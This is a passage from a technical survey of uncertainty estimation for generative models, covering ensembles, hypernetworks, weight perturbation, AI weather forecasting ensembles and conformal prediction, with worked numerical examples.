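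Ray and colleagues attribute this to the problem being local: the unknown at one place depends mainly on measurements nearby. They prove that the generator gives the correct distribution for a small patch of the unknown, whatever the measurements elsewhere, under three conditions:

- The true distribution for the patch depends only on the measurements near it.
- The generator has learned to ignore the other measurements too.
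- For at least one setting of the distant measurements, the generator is correct for every possible pattern of nearby ones.

The last condition is demanding because the generator must be right about all local patterns. A NotMNIST letter is new as a whole, but its strokes and edges may be much like those in handwritten digits. Ray and colleagues say proving the conditions for their own problems would be very difficult, and they rely on numerical checks. The theorem also covers each patch separately, so it doesn't guarantee that distant parts of an image vary together correctly.

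The two studies reasonably treat the same symbols in opposite ways. A digit classifier should reject a letter because none of its ten labels is correct, but a model that recovers temperatures doesn't need to, since the physics of heat flow is the same for letters and digits. If the conditions of the theorem hold, the correct spread for a patch depends only on the nearby measurements, so it should not rise just because the whole image is new.

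A test of the spread on unfamiliar inputs must therefore also record the errors. The box-closing test does this, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. The hot-spot test cannot, because the altered weather never occurred, so there is no true map six hours later to compare with the forecast. Its AUROC measures how well a score detects tampering with the input, not how wrong the forecasts are.

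### Extrapolation from a stated assumption

Local structure is one reason why a generator might be right on new inputs. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) give another in *Engression*, which introduced the method of that name. Engression trains a conditional generator on the energy loss described earlier, and its argument for extrapolation depends on where the noise enters. In the usual regression model, noise is added after the function:

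y = g(x) + η

Shen and Meinshausen consider models in which it is added before:

y = g(x + η)

In the second model, noise pushes the argument of g beyond the range of x, so the outputs contain information about g outside that range. Suppose g(u) = u², the training inputs run from 1 to 2, and η is uniform between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the outputs run from 1 to 9, because x + η runs from 1 to 3. A generator that fits this whole distribution has learned g up to 3, so it can predict that the median output at x = 3 is g(3) = 9, even though no training input exceeds 2. In the usual model, outputs at x = 2 would contain no information about g(3).

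The argument holds only if g is always increasing or always decreasing and the noise has the same distribution at every x. Even then, the data determine g only as far beyond the training inputs as the noise extends. If η were between −0.1 and 0.1, they would determine g only up to 2.1.

The spread is harder to extrapolate than the median. At x = 3, the argument x + η runs from 2 to 4, and the training data determine g only up to 3. The true variance at x = 3 is 12.1, but it would be about 2.8 if g almost stopped rising just above 3, which the data could not rule out. So even when the assumption is correct, much of the spread at x = 3 still depends on the network's smoothness.

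With enough data, a user can test part of the assumption on inputs within the training range. In this example, x + η lies between 1 and 2 for the upper half of the outputs at x = 1 and for the lower half at x = 2. The two halves should therefore have the same distribution, with values between 1 and 4, and the user can reject this model if they don't. Matching halves would support the model within the training range, but the user would still be assuming that the noise enters in the same way at x = 3 until someone collects data there.

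## Adding uncertainty about the model itself

The spread of samples from a single generator may stay narrow on unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't include the second term of the law of total variance, which is the variance of the mean prediction across plausible models. Estimating that term requires several models, and the result depends on where they come from and how many there are.

### The two-level estimate

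The recipe for one generator becomes the inner loop of a larger one:

1. Train or sample K models.
2. For the input x, draw N outputs from each model, with new noise every time.
3. Compute each model's sample mean m_k and sample variance s_k², using the divisor N − 1.
4. Average the K variances to estimate the data noise.
5. Take the variance of the K means, using the divisor K − 1, and subtract the data noise divided by N. The result estimates the model uncertainty.
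6. Add the two estimates to get the total variance.

In symbols, with m̄ for the average of the K means:

V_within = (1/K) · Σ_k s_k²

V_between = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_k (m_k − m̄)² − V_within/N

The subtraction in step 5 removes Monte Carlo error. Each m_k is an average of N draws, so it has a random error with variance V_within/N. These errors are independent, so the K means would differ even if all the models were identical.

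Suppose we take 20 draws from each of five models, and the models have means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and a variance of 4 each. The sample variance of the five means is 10/4 = 2.5. Monte Carlo error accounts for 4/20 = 0.2 of this, so the model uncertainty is 2.3 and the total variance is 6.3. With only one of these models, we would report a variance of 4 and a mean anywhere from 8 to 12, depending on the model.

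When the models nearly agree, the corrected value can be negative. This means N is too small to detect any disagreement, and users normally report zero.

Pooling all 100 outputs and computing one variance is simpler, but it gives 5.9 here instead of 6.3. The pooled formula treats the outputs as 100 independent draws, although they come from only five models, so it includes only about four fifths of the model uncertainty. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) derives unbiased estimators of more general kinds of variance for the same two-level design. These estimators need at least two outputs from each model.

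### How many models are enough

Five models give only a crude estimate of how much models vary. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a confidence interval for the variance across trained networks, which assumes that their predictions are normally distributed. In the example, the estimated variance is 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 20.6. The next table gives the ends of this interval as multiples of the estimated variance.

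| Number of models K | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.6 |

Drawing more outputs from each model hardly improves the estimate of model uncertainty. With 20 draws from each of five models, the user can estimate the model uncertainty of 2.3 with a standard error of about 1.8. If the user could get 25 models, the same 100 draws, split into four per model, would reduce the standard error to about 1.0.

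If producing a new model takes almost no compute, two draws from each are enough. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) describes an unbiased estimator that uses three evaluations at a time. For generators, an estimator of this kind could take outputs a and b from one model and c from another, and average a · (b − c) over many triples. The average of a · b estimates the mean of the squared model means, because a and b have independent noise. The average of a · c estimates the square of the overall mean. The difference between these averages estimates the variance of the model means without bias, so there is no Monte Carlo error to subtract.

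The estimate also covers only the variation caused by whatever was changed between the models. Retraining on the same data from different random starts measures the variation due to training, but not the variation that a different sample of data would cause. Training each model on a random resample of the data would include some of that variation.

### Generating weights with a hypernetwork

Training many models separately takes a lot of compute, so several methods are designed to produce many models from one training run. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) presents HyperDM, which uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Training updates only the hypernetwork, which maps a random noise vector to a full set of weights for a conditional diffusion model. Each new noise vector therefore gives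 a new model, and the user samples outputs from each one as in the two-level recipe.

Chan and colleagues first tested HyperDM on a noisy sine curve. With 500 training points and true noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, it estimated data noise of 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64. The estimates are close except for the first, which is twice the true value.

To test model uncertainty, they fixed the noise variance at 0.01 and varied the number of training points. The true model uncertainty is unknown, so they checked only that the estimate fell as the data grew. They also trained a Bayesian neural network for comparison. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives 0.01/n as a rough comparison. This is the squared standard error of a single average of all n points.

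| Training points n | HyperDM | Bayesian network | 0.01/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00019 | 0.091 | 0.00010 |
| 200 | 0.000022 | 0.071 | 0.00005 |
| 400 | 0.000012 | 0.050 | 0.000025 |
| 800 | 0.0000018 | 0.012 | 0.0000125 |

Both methods get the direction right, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least 400. HyperDM's estimates look too small, because three of its four values are below the yardstick, and learning a whole curve should leave more uncertainty than estimating one average. The smallest value may not reflect any disagreement between models, because HyperDM's formula does not subtract Monte Carlo error, which contributes at least 0.000001 with 10,000 draws per model.

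The small values may come from the training loss, a squared error that pushes the spread towards zero here as it did in the collapsed GANs. The remaining disagreement therefore probably depends on how training went. Chan and colleagues instead argue that the generated weights stay varied because many different weights give plausible predictions.

### Separate maps on altered inputs

For the main test of HyperDM, Chan and colleagues trained it to forecast surface temperature six hours ahead, using 1,240 January maps from 2009 to 2018 and holding out 200 of them. They then added a hot spot over northeastern Canada to one input, drew 100 forecasts from each of ten generated models, and made separate maps of data noise and model uncertainty.

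The hot spot stood out more clearly in HyperDM's map of model uncertainty than in the map from ten separately trained diffusion models. A third method, dropout, missed the hot spot and highlighted the central United States instead. All three data-noise maps had lower values over the ocean than over North America, as expected, because water temperature changes more slowly.

They ran a similar test on CT scans by adding metal implants along the spine. HyperDM and the ten-model ensemble both highlighted the implants in their maps of model uncertainty, while dropout did not.

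Separating the two terms in these maps lets a reader tell where the forecast is inherently uncertain and where the models lack relevant data. But each result shows a single altered input, with no detection rate or measurement of error. Tsakonas and colleagues' larger hot-spot test is stronger evidence that disagreement can reveal this kind of change. Chan and colleagues also cite advice to disregard the data-noise estimate wherever model uncertainty is high. That seems sensible, since the estimate there averages models with little relevant data.

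HyperDM is much faster to train than an ensemble. On the CT data, training took 49 minutes, compared with 441 for the ten-model ensemble, and HyperDM's average images were slightly more accurate, with a PSNR of 35.2 dB against 35.0. Producing 1,000 samples took a little over three minutes with either method. HyperDM is hard to use on large models mainly because a hypernetwork usually needs an output for every weight it generates, so it grows with the model.

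### Sampling weights around one trained model

The Laplace approximation needs no special training. It places a normal distribution over the weights, centered on their trained values. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. Sampling from it gives slightly different models. The approximation does not cover very different weights that would fit the data equally well.

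Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply it to the last layer of pretrained image generators. They pass the same noise vector through the original model and five sampled ones, then convert the images to numerical features with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They call the variability of these features generative uncertainty. When they compared pixels instead, the measure depended too much on cluttered backgrounds.

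They generated 12,000 images from the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. For one model, the selected images had an FID of 7.89, compared with 9.46 for a random selection. BayesDiff, an earlier method that tracks pixel variance through the denoising steps, reached 9.16. The selected images were somewhat less diverse.

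The score can require little extra compute. With five sampled models and 50 denoising steps each, it takes 250 extra network passes per image. On a second image generator, one sampled model and 25 steps still gave an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random selection.

Gupta and colleagues argue that uncertainty about earlier layers also affects the output, so accounting for the last layer alone is not enough. Their method, FLARE, uses a random subset of weights from the whole network. It holds the sampling noise fixed and, at each denoising step, calculates how strongly the output depends on those weights and adds the resulting variance to a running total.

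FLARE was tested on artificial time series by keeping the least uncertain half or quarter of the generated series, then training a discriminator to tell those from real ones. The table shows the discriminator's AUROC. A value near 0.5 is best because it means the discriminator does little better than chance.

| Time series | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
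| Waves of changing frequency | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Fading waves | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

This is good evidence for including earlier layers, at least on small problems. The ImageNet results show that the last layer can still be useful on large ones. Both studies test whether the score picks out poor samples, so neither shows that the variance is the right size for an error bar.

A still simpler method is to add random noise to the weights. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues did this with four weather models that normally give one forecast per input. They multiplied each selected weight by 1 plus a small, normally distributed random number and ran the model again. They scored the resulting ensembles on forecasts ten days ahead from 112 starting times, using a CRPS-based score where 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as a forecast from past climate. The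 ensembles scored 0.04 to 0.13 below the best model trained to produce probabilistic forecasts.

That is a small loss for a method that requires no additional training, but the method does need tuning. Noise worked best in the first part of the network for one model and in the last part for another. Perturbing the weights also tended to shift the whole map in one direction, which gave the global average too much spread. Because Adamov and colleagues chose the amount of noise by its effect on forecast scores, the spread does not measure how well the training data determine the weights. There is little reason to expect the spread to be right for unfamiliar inputs.

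### Comparing models at the same noise

Generative uncertainty compares models' outputs at one fixed noise vector, whereas the two-level estimate first averages each model's outputs over the noise. The results can differ a lot. For example, the generators x + 2z and x − 2z have the same predictive distribution because z and −z are equally likely, so the true variance between their means is 0. But at z = 1 they return x + 2 and x − 2, and the variance between their outputs, averaged over z, is 4.

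The models' average disagreement at fixed noise can never be smaller than the variance between their means, but it can be much larger. It is most meaningful when the models map noise to outputs in nearly the same way. Slightly altered copies of one network probably do this, but nothing makes separately trained networks do so.

*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) also compares outputs at fixed noise, but uses existing models. It studies text-to-image generators built as a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several alternative sets of weights, called experts. The main model combines four publicly available image generators. Normally the network blends the outputs of the experts it selects. EMoE instead sends the same prompt and starting noise through each expert at the first such layer, and measures how much the network's internal values differ after one denoising step.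 Fixing the noise prevents ordinary variation between samples from being counted as disagreement between experts.

On 40,000 English captions, prompts with more disagreement gave images that matched the text slightly less well. The average CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.6 in the quarter of prompts with the least disagreement to 31.2 in the quarter with the most. The average score fell much further, from 31.4 to 16.4, when Berry and colleagues translated 10,000 captions into Finnish. Disagreement separated Finnish from English prompts with an AUROC of 0.74. Across 25 languages, the correlation between average disagreement and average CLIP score was −0.79.

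Of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", which is the same word in English, 47% fell in the quarter with the least disagreement. This suggests that the disagreement depends on how well the model has learned particular words, not just on the language of the prompt.

EMoE is also fast, raising the time per image only from 3.6 to 4.5 seconds. Berry and colleagues estimate that training a comparable ensemble would take about 150,000 GPU-hours per model. But EMoE's experts are not random draws from the models that fit one dataset. One specializes in realistic photographs and another in anime, so they may disagree about style on prompts that both handle well. Style is unlikely to fully explain the results, because Berry and colleagues also got useful results from four closely related models. They acknowledge that the method fails if the experts are nearly identical. Like the other fixed-noise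 scores, EMoE can rank prompts but does not give a variance to add to the data noise.

### Four separately trained weather models

The Functional Generative Network (FGN), the Google DeepMind weather model, uses both levels of the recipe in a full-scale forecasting system. Alet and colleagues trained four models from different random starts. For the tests, they drew 14 forecasts from each model, 56 in total, and used the same model for every step of a forecast.

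Within each model, the 32-number noise vector enters normalization layers throughout the network and changes how they rescale their values. Alet and colleagues interpret this as a random perturbation of the weights:

weights = θ + Δ · z

Here θ is the average set of weights and Δ is a learned matrix that converts the noise z into changes in the weights. The same changes apply at every location, which probably helps keep each forecast map coherent. HyperDM also turns noise into weights, but it uses them to represent model uncertainty, while FGN's perturbations represent data noise. As with epistemic neural networks, the difference comes from the loss, because HyperDM's squared error trains each set of weights to fit the data by itself.

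On 2023 weather, FGN's spread/skill ratio was close to 1 at all forecast lengths up to 15 days. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's for 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. These results are strong evidence that the total spread is about right on familiar weather. They don't show whether FGN divides that spread correctly between data noise and model uncertainty, since too much of one could make up for too little of the other.

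It is also unclear how much using four models helps. A single smaller model with 12-hour steps already beat GenCast by 4% on average. The full system raised this to 6.5%, but it has larger networks and shorter steps as well as three more models, and any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

Alet and colleagues found that one of their training runs had produced a model with unstable forecasts, and they replaced it. In an ensemble of four, one such model could dominate the variance between the models' means. They also point out that taking equal numbers of forecasts from each model breaks the independence assumption behind the usual corrections for sample size. By the earlier pooling formula, the variance of all 56 forecasts includes on average only about 76% of the model uncertainty.

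### Uncertainty about the weather and about the model

FGN starts all its forecasts from the same estimate of the present weather. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, vary both this estimate and the model's weights. Their system, Pangu-Bayes, learns an independent normal distribution for each weight of a forecasting network. It draws eight sets of weights and runs six forecasts with each set, 48 in total. At every six-hour step, a second network adds a small random change to the current weather map. The variance within each set of weights therefore represents uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and the variance between sets represents model uncertainty.

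The published formula for the variance between sets omits the correction for Monte Carlo error, which matters with only six forecasts per set. If the variance within sets were 4 and all eight models had the same predictive distribution, the formula would still give a model uncertainty of about 0.67 instead of zero.

Hu and colleagues compared forecasts of 88 tropical cyclones in 2023 that varied only the weather with forecasts that varied only the model's weights. Varying the weather predicted the track better from at least one starting time for 69 cyclones, and varying the weights predicted the intensity better from at least one for 58.

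These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a cyclone with only two starting times would meet either condition 75% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Hu and colleagues also report error reductions of 26% to 29% for tracks, and smaller, mixed results for intensity. But they calculated these figures from starting times that already showed the expected pattern, and they warn that the figures do not apply to cyclones in general.

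A larger variance did not mean a better forecast. In the same selected cases, varying the weights usually gave a wider spread of cyclone positions, but varying the weather gave more accurate tracks. So a large model-uncertainty term does not by itself show that the ensemble includes the right alternatives. The system's overall calibration was also mixed, with a spread/skill ratio fairly close to 1 for surface temperature over the first days but too low for winds at several forecast lengths.

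### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. Suppose the correct mean in the five-model example is 14. The models average 10, so they share an error of 4, which contributes 16 to the expected squared error of a prediction. The estimated model uncertainty is 2.3 whether the correct mean is 14 or 10. Adding models would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 16.

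Models trained separately on the same data often share errors, as in the earlier ensemble that smoothed over a hard-to-learn curve. They also learn the same errors from flawed training data. Nath and colleagues note that AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather that have known errors in African rainfall. FGN's four models all learn from such data, so they can agree on a biased forecast.

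Using different architectures or data sources should make shared errors less likely, but most of the methods in this section keep both fixed. Hu and colleagues state that their distribution over weights leaves out uncertainty about the architecture, the training data and changes in the inputs. High disagreement shows that at least some of the models are wrong, but low disagreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may all share the same error.

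The benefit of an ensemble must also justify the computation needed to train it, which grows with K. Each FGN model took about 490 chip-days to train on Google's AI chips, or nearly 2,000 for all four, although many chips running in parallel finished each model in about three days. Forecasting need not take more computation, because the user can divide the same number of draws among the models.

Calibrating a single forecast against observations may provide part of the benefit with less computation. Nath and colleagues used observed rainfall to convert the outputs of FGN and GraphCast, an older model that gives a single forecast, into calibrated probabilities, then compared the two. Over the period when both were available, their skill was comparable overall, but FGN was significantly better at longer forecast lengths.

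## Correcting the intervals with held-out data

Held-out cases can also correct a spread that is too wide or too narrow, without retraining the model. These are called calibration cases, and a separate held-out set is useful for checking the result.

### Multiplying the spread by one factor

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor s. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) treats the errors as normal and picks the s that makes the calibration errors most probable. With predicted means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, this means minimizing

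log s + 1/(2s²) · average of [(yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ]²

The minimum is at

s = √( average of [(yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ]² )

so s is the typical error measured in predicted standard deviations. For generator A in the earlier comparison, whose spread was a third of the right size for every kind of input, s is 3 and the correction is complete. For generator B, which had the same spread for easy and hard inputs, s is 1 and nothing changes.

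The factor s also depends on the number of draws. For a perfect generator with normal outputs, s would be about 1.55 with five draws per case and 1.02 with 100, because the sample mean and variance have sampling error. The user should therefore take the same number of draws in calibration as in later use.

A single factor can't correct a biased mean or change which cases have the larger spread. It also can't repair complete collapse, because any multiple of zero is zero. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) got better results from a curve that converts each predicted variance into a corrected one. The curve can scale small and large variances by different factors, but it never decreases, so it can't reverse their ranking either. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) prefers the single factor because it is less likely to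 overfit, and found that it worked about as well as a much more complex method.

The required factor can be large. *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (2026) tests a diffusion model on climate models not seen in training. The median factor was about 12. Rescaling raised the coverage of 96% intervals from 21% to 87% and improved the CRPS for 11 of the 14 held-out climate models. After rescaling, the ratio of spread to error averaged 1.0 but ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 across climate models, so the corrected spread was still badly wrong for some of them.

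### Conformal prediction step by step

To turn a rescaled standard deviation into a 90% interval, the user still has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually normal. Conformal prediction avoids this by taking the width directly from the calibration errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to apply it to any measure of uncertainty, and they list the variance over a generative model's noise samples as one choice. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

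1. Set aside n calibration cases.
2. For each one, draw samples from the generator and compute their mean and standard deviation.
3. Compute the score |y − mean| / standard deviation.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new input, report the interval from mean − q · standard deviation to mean + q · standard deviation.

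With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 2.1, each interval is the mean ± 2.1 standard deviations. A prediction with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 then gets an interval from 5.8 to 14.2.

If the generator's errors are normal and its mean is unbiased, a correct spread would need only 1.645 standard deviations. Since 1.645/2.1 is 0.78, the generator's spread was about 22% too small under these assumptions. This estimate is rough, because with 99 cases q has a sampling error of about 9%.

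### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the interval contains the true output with probability at least 90%. When no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1). The proof uses the new case's score, which can't be computed until the true output is known. Exchangeability makes that score equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. The interval contains the true output exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, which happens for 90 of the 100 ranks.

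The proof holds even if the generator is inaccurate or its outputs aren't normal, but it requires the scoring rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration cases. If the generator had trained on them, their scores would probably be too small. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n and the only valid interval is infinite.

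The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. The long-run coverage from a single set of 99 cases typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation). With 1,000 cases the difference is about 1 point, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider a set of that size sufficient for most purposes.

The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, so it ensures marginal but not conditional calibration. Conformal prediction gives 90% coverage on all four kinds of input for generator A, but for generator B it gives 90% overall and still only 74% on the hardest kind. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the right coverage at every input without further assumptions. If groups are known in advance and each has enough cases, calibrating them separately can guarantee the right coverage within each group. *pADAM* (2026), a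 diffusion model for several kinds of physics problem, calibrates each combination of problem class and task separately because the scale of the uncertainty differs between them.

Dividing by the standard deviation works badly when the spread is close to zero, because the scores become enormous. An alternative is to start from percentiles of the samples and widen the interval by a fixed amount:

score = max(5th percentile − y, y − 95th percentile)

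If the percentiles are 6 and 15 and q is 0.8, the interval runs from 5.2 to 15.8. A negative q would narrow it. This version keeps any skew in the samples. If the generator has completely collapsed, every interval has the same width. Coverage is still valid on average, but the widths don't show which inputs are hard to predict.

### Regions built from the samples

All these methods return one interval, which is a poor summary for the robot that can pass an obstacle at −1 or +1, because an interval that covers both actions also contains 0, where the obstacle is. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) solves this by building the region from the samples. Its method, PCP, scores each calibration example by the distance from the true output to the nearest of K samples. Calibration turns these scores into a radius r, and the region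 for a new input is everything within r of at least one of its K samples. The robot would get two short intervals, one around each safe action.

The guarantee is the same as before, because fresh, independent samples for each case keep the scores exchangeable. The region also works for outputs with several components. When Wang and colleagues predicted where New York taxi passengers would get out, PCP's regions had 90% coverage and less than half the area of the smallest regions from methods that give one interval each for latitude and longitude.

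One comparison on single-output data included PCP and several other methods, one of which widens intervals between learned percentiles. PCP and the percentile intervals both averaged 90% coverage on the four datasets in the table. The last two columns give the estimated coverage in the worst-covered slice of inputs.

| Dataset | Size, PCP | Size, percentile intervals | Worst slice, PCP | Worst slice, percentile intervals |
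|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 128 | 404 | 86% | 89% |
| Protein structure | 11.5 | 13.0 | 89% | 89% |
| Facebook comments | 10.0 | 13.8 | 82% | 88% |
| Air temperature | 2.1 | 3.6 | 90% | 87% |

PCP's regions are smaller in every row, but on the Facebook data they miss the true value more often where coverage is worst. One likely reason is that r is the same for every input, while the distance from the true value to the nearest sample tends to grow with the spread. Coverage is then too low for inputs with a large spread and too high for inputs with a small one.

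Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, point out another weakness. Every sample gets a ball of the same size, so a stray sample adds as much to the region as one in a dense group. Their method, CP4Gen, first sorts the samples into K clusters and fits a normal distribution to each. The score is

−log of the largest value of (cluster's share of samples) × (cluster's normal density at y)

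and the region is a union of at most K ellipsoids. Yang and colleagues choose the K that gives the smallest regions on data separate from the calibration cases.

In tests with flow-matching models and 30 samples per case, CP4Gen's regions for bike rentals were 18% smaller than PCP's with the same 90% coverage. On one set of Facebook comments, they were 21% smaller with the same 91% coverage. Some of CP4Gen's gains on artificial data are less clear because coverage also fell. On a dataset of two concentric circles, its regions were 8% smaller, but coverage was 87% compared with PCP's 91%.

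One cluster worked best on nine of the eleven real datasets. Most of the improvement on those datasets can't come from separating modes, so a single well-calibrated region may be enough for many problems. The taxi data, by contrast, did best with all 30 samples kept as separate clusters.

Small regions can also come at the expense of hard inputs. With one cluster and a single-number output, the CP4Gen region is

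mean ± σ · √(2(c − log σ))

where calibration sets the constant c. The multiple of σ gets smaller as σ grows. Suppose a perfect generator has a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 4 for the rest. The table, calculated from this formula, compares the result with the standardized score from the five steps above.

| Standard deviation | Half-width, standardized score | Coverage | Half-width, CP4Gen score | Coverage |
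|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 90% | 2.2 | 97% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 90% | 5.5 | 83% |
| Average | 4.1 | 90% | 3.8 | 90% |

The CP4Gen intervals are 7% shorter on average, but they cover the hard inputs only 83% of the time, even though the generator's spread was exactly right. Comparisons of average size should therefore include coverage by group.

### A worst-case score for comparing generators

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reliability*, use conformal prediction to compare generators instead of to set error bars. They look for the worst output a model might plausibly give. For a model that writes captions for images, the procedure is as follows:

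1. Train a variational autoencoder that compresses the model's captions into short vectors.
2. Fit a region of these vectors for each image, and enlarge it on calibration cases until it contains the model's own caption 90% of the time.
3. Search the region for the caption that matches the image least, and report its similarity to the image.

Ranking models by their worst-case scores can reverse a ranking based on average quality. Among four captioning models, BLIP-base had the lowest average similarity to the images but the best worst-case score. Among four image generators, SD3-M had the highest average similarity to the reference images but the lowest worst-case score. The image generators' worst-case scores differed only slightly, from −0.148 for SD3-M to −0.137 for the best model.

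The 90% here refers to the model's own outputs, so a model that is consistently wrong can have perfect coverage. The guarantee also assumes that the autoencoder reproduces the distribution of those outputs. Gao and colleagues found that coverage fails when the autoencoder's reconstruction error is large. The score therefore seems useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show how far a particular prediction may be from the truth.

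### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The conformal guarantee fails if the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the drop in coverage on 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, 90% intervals around a linear regression contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they resampled the test cases so that some inputs became more common and others rarer, coverage fell to 82.2%.

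Their remedy is to weight the calibration scores. Each score counts in proportion to

w(x) = how common x is among new cases ÷ how common x is among calibration cases

and q becomes a weighted percentile. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%. In practice the user has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, which requires many new inputs but not their true outputs. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) did this for a model of physical systems called spin glasses, and coverage rose from 81.2% to 89.8%, against a target of 90%.

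Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cases are easy and 20 are hard, but new cases are half easy and half hard. The easy cases then get a weight of 0.625 and the hard cases 2.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 64 instead of 100. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that aiming for a suitably higher coverage gives regions that are valid with high probability for the user's particular calibration set.

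*KMM-CP* (2026) also requires new inputs to lie where there are calibration inputs for the weighted guarantee to hold. The method gives the new case its own weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% interval is infinite and therefore uninformative.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a coverage target of 95%. On familiar inputs, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. On conditions absent from training, such as concrete older than any specimen in the data, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always return an interval, some of them conformal, fell to between 40% and 75%. The weighted conformal method's coverage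 stayed near 95% on average when it returned an interval, but it returned none 85% of the time. For concrete, it covered only 67% of the few cases where it returned one.

Weighting also assumes that the distribution of y for a given x stays the same. This is often false in inverse problems, where a new patient group can change the posterior. In the earlier example, the training unknowns were centered at 0 and the new group's at 4. Intervals with exactly 90% coverage on the training population would contain the truth for only 12% of the new group. Weighting would not help, because the calibration scores there have the same distribution at every x, so any weights give the same q. A few calibration cases from the new group would reveal the problem.

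The CP4Gen tests may include a milder failure. Yang and colleagues calibrated on a climate model's simulated rainfall for 1950 to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2100. Coverage for the average rainfall in each hemisphere was 84% with CP4Gen and 85% with PCP, while coverage for three other summaries of the same rainfall was 88% to 92%. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the lower coverage to the change of period, but they say that real data usually violate exchangeability and suggest continually updated calibration as an extension.

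A simple version of such updating adjusts q after every case. With a 90% target and a step size g, q rises by 0.9g when the interval misses the truth and falls by 0.1g when it doesn't. The changes balance when 10% of intervals miss. Adding them up over T cases gives

share of misses − 10% = (final q − initial q) / (g · T)

If g is 0.1 and q rises from 2.1 to 3.1 over 1,000 forecasts, 11% of the intervals miss. This holds for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not, but only as a long-run average. After a sudden change, many intervals may miss before q catches up. The user must also learn the true output soon after each prediction, which is usual in weather forecasting but not in medical imaging.
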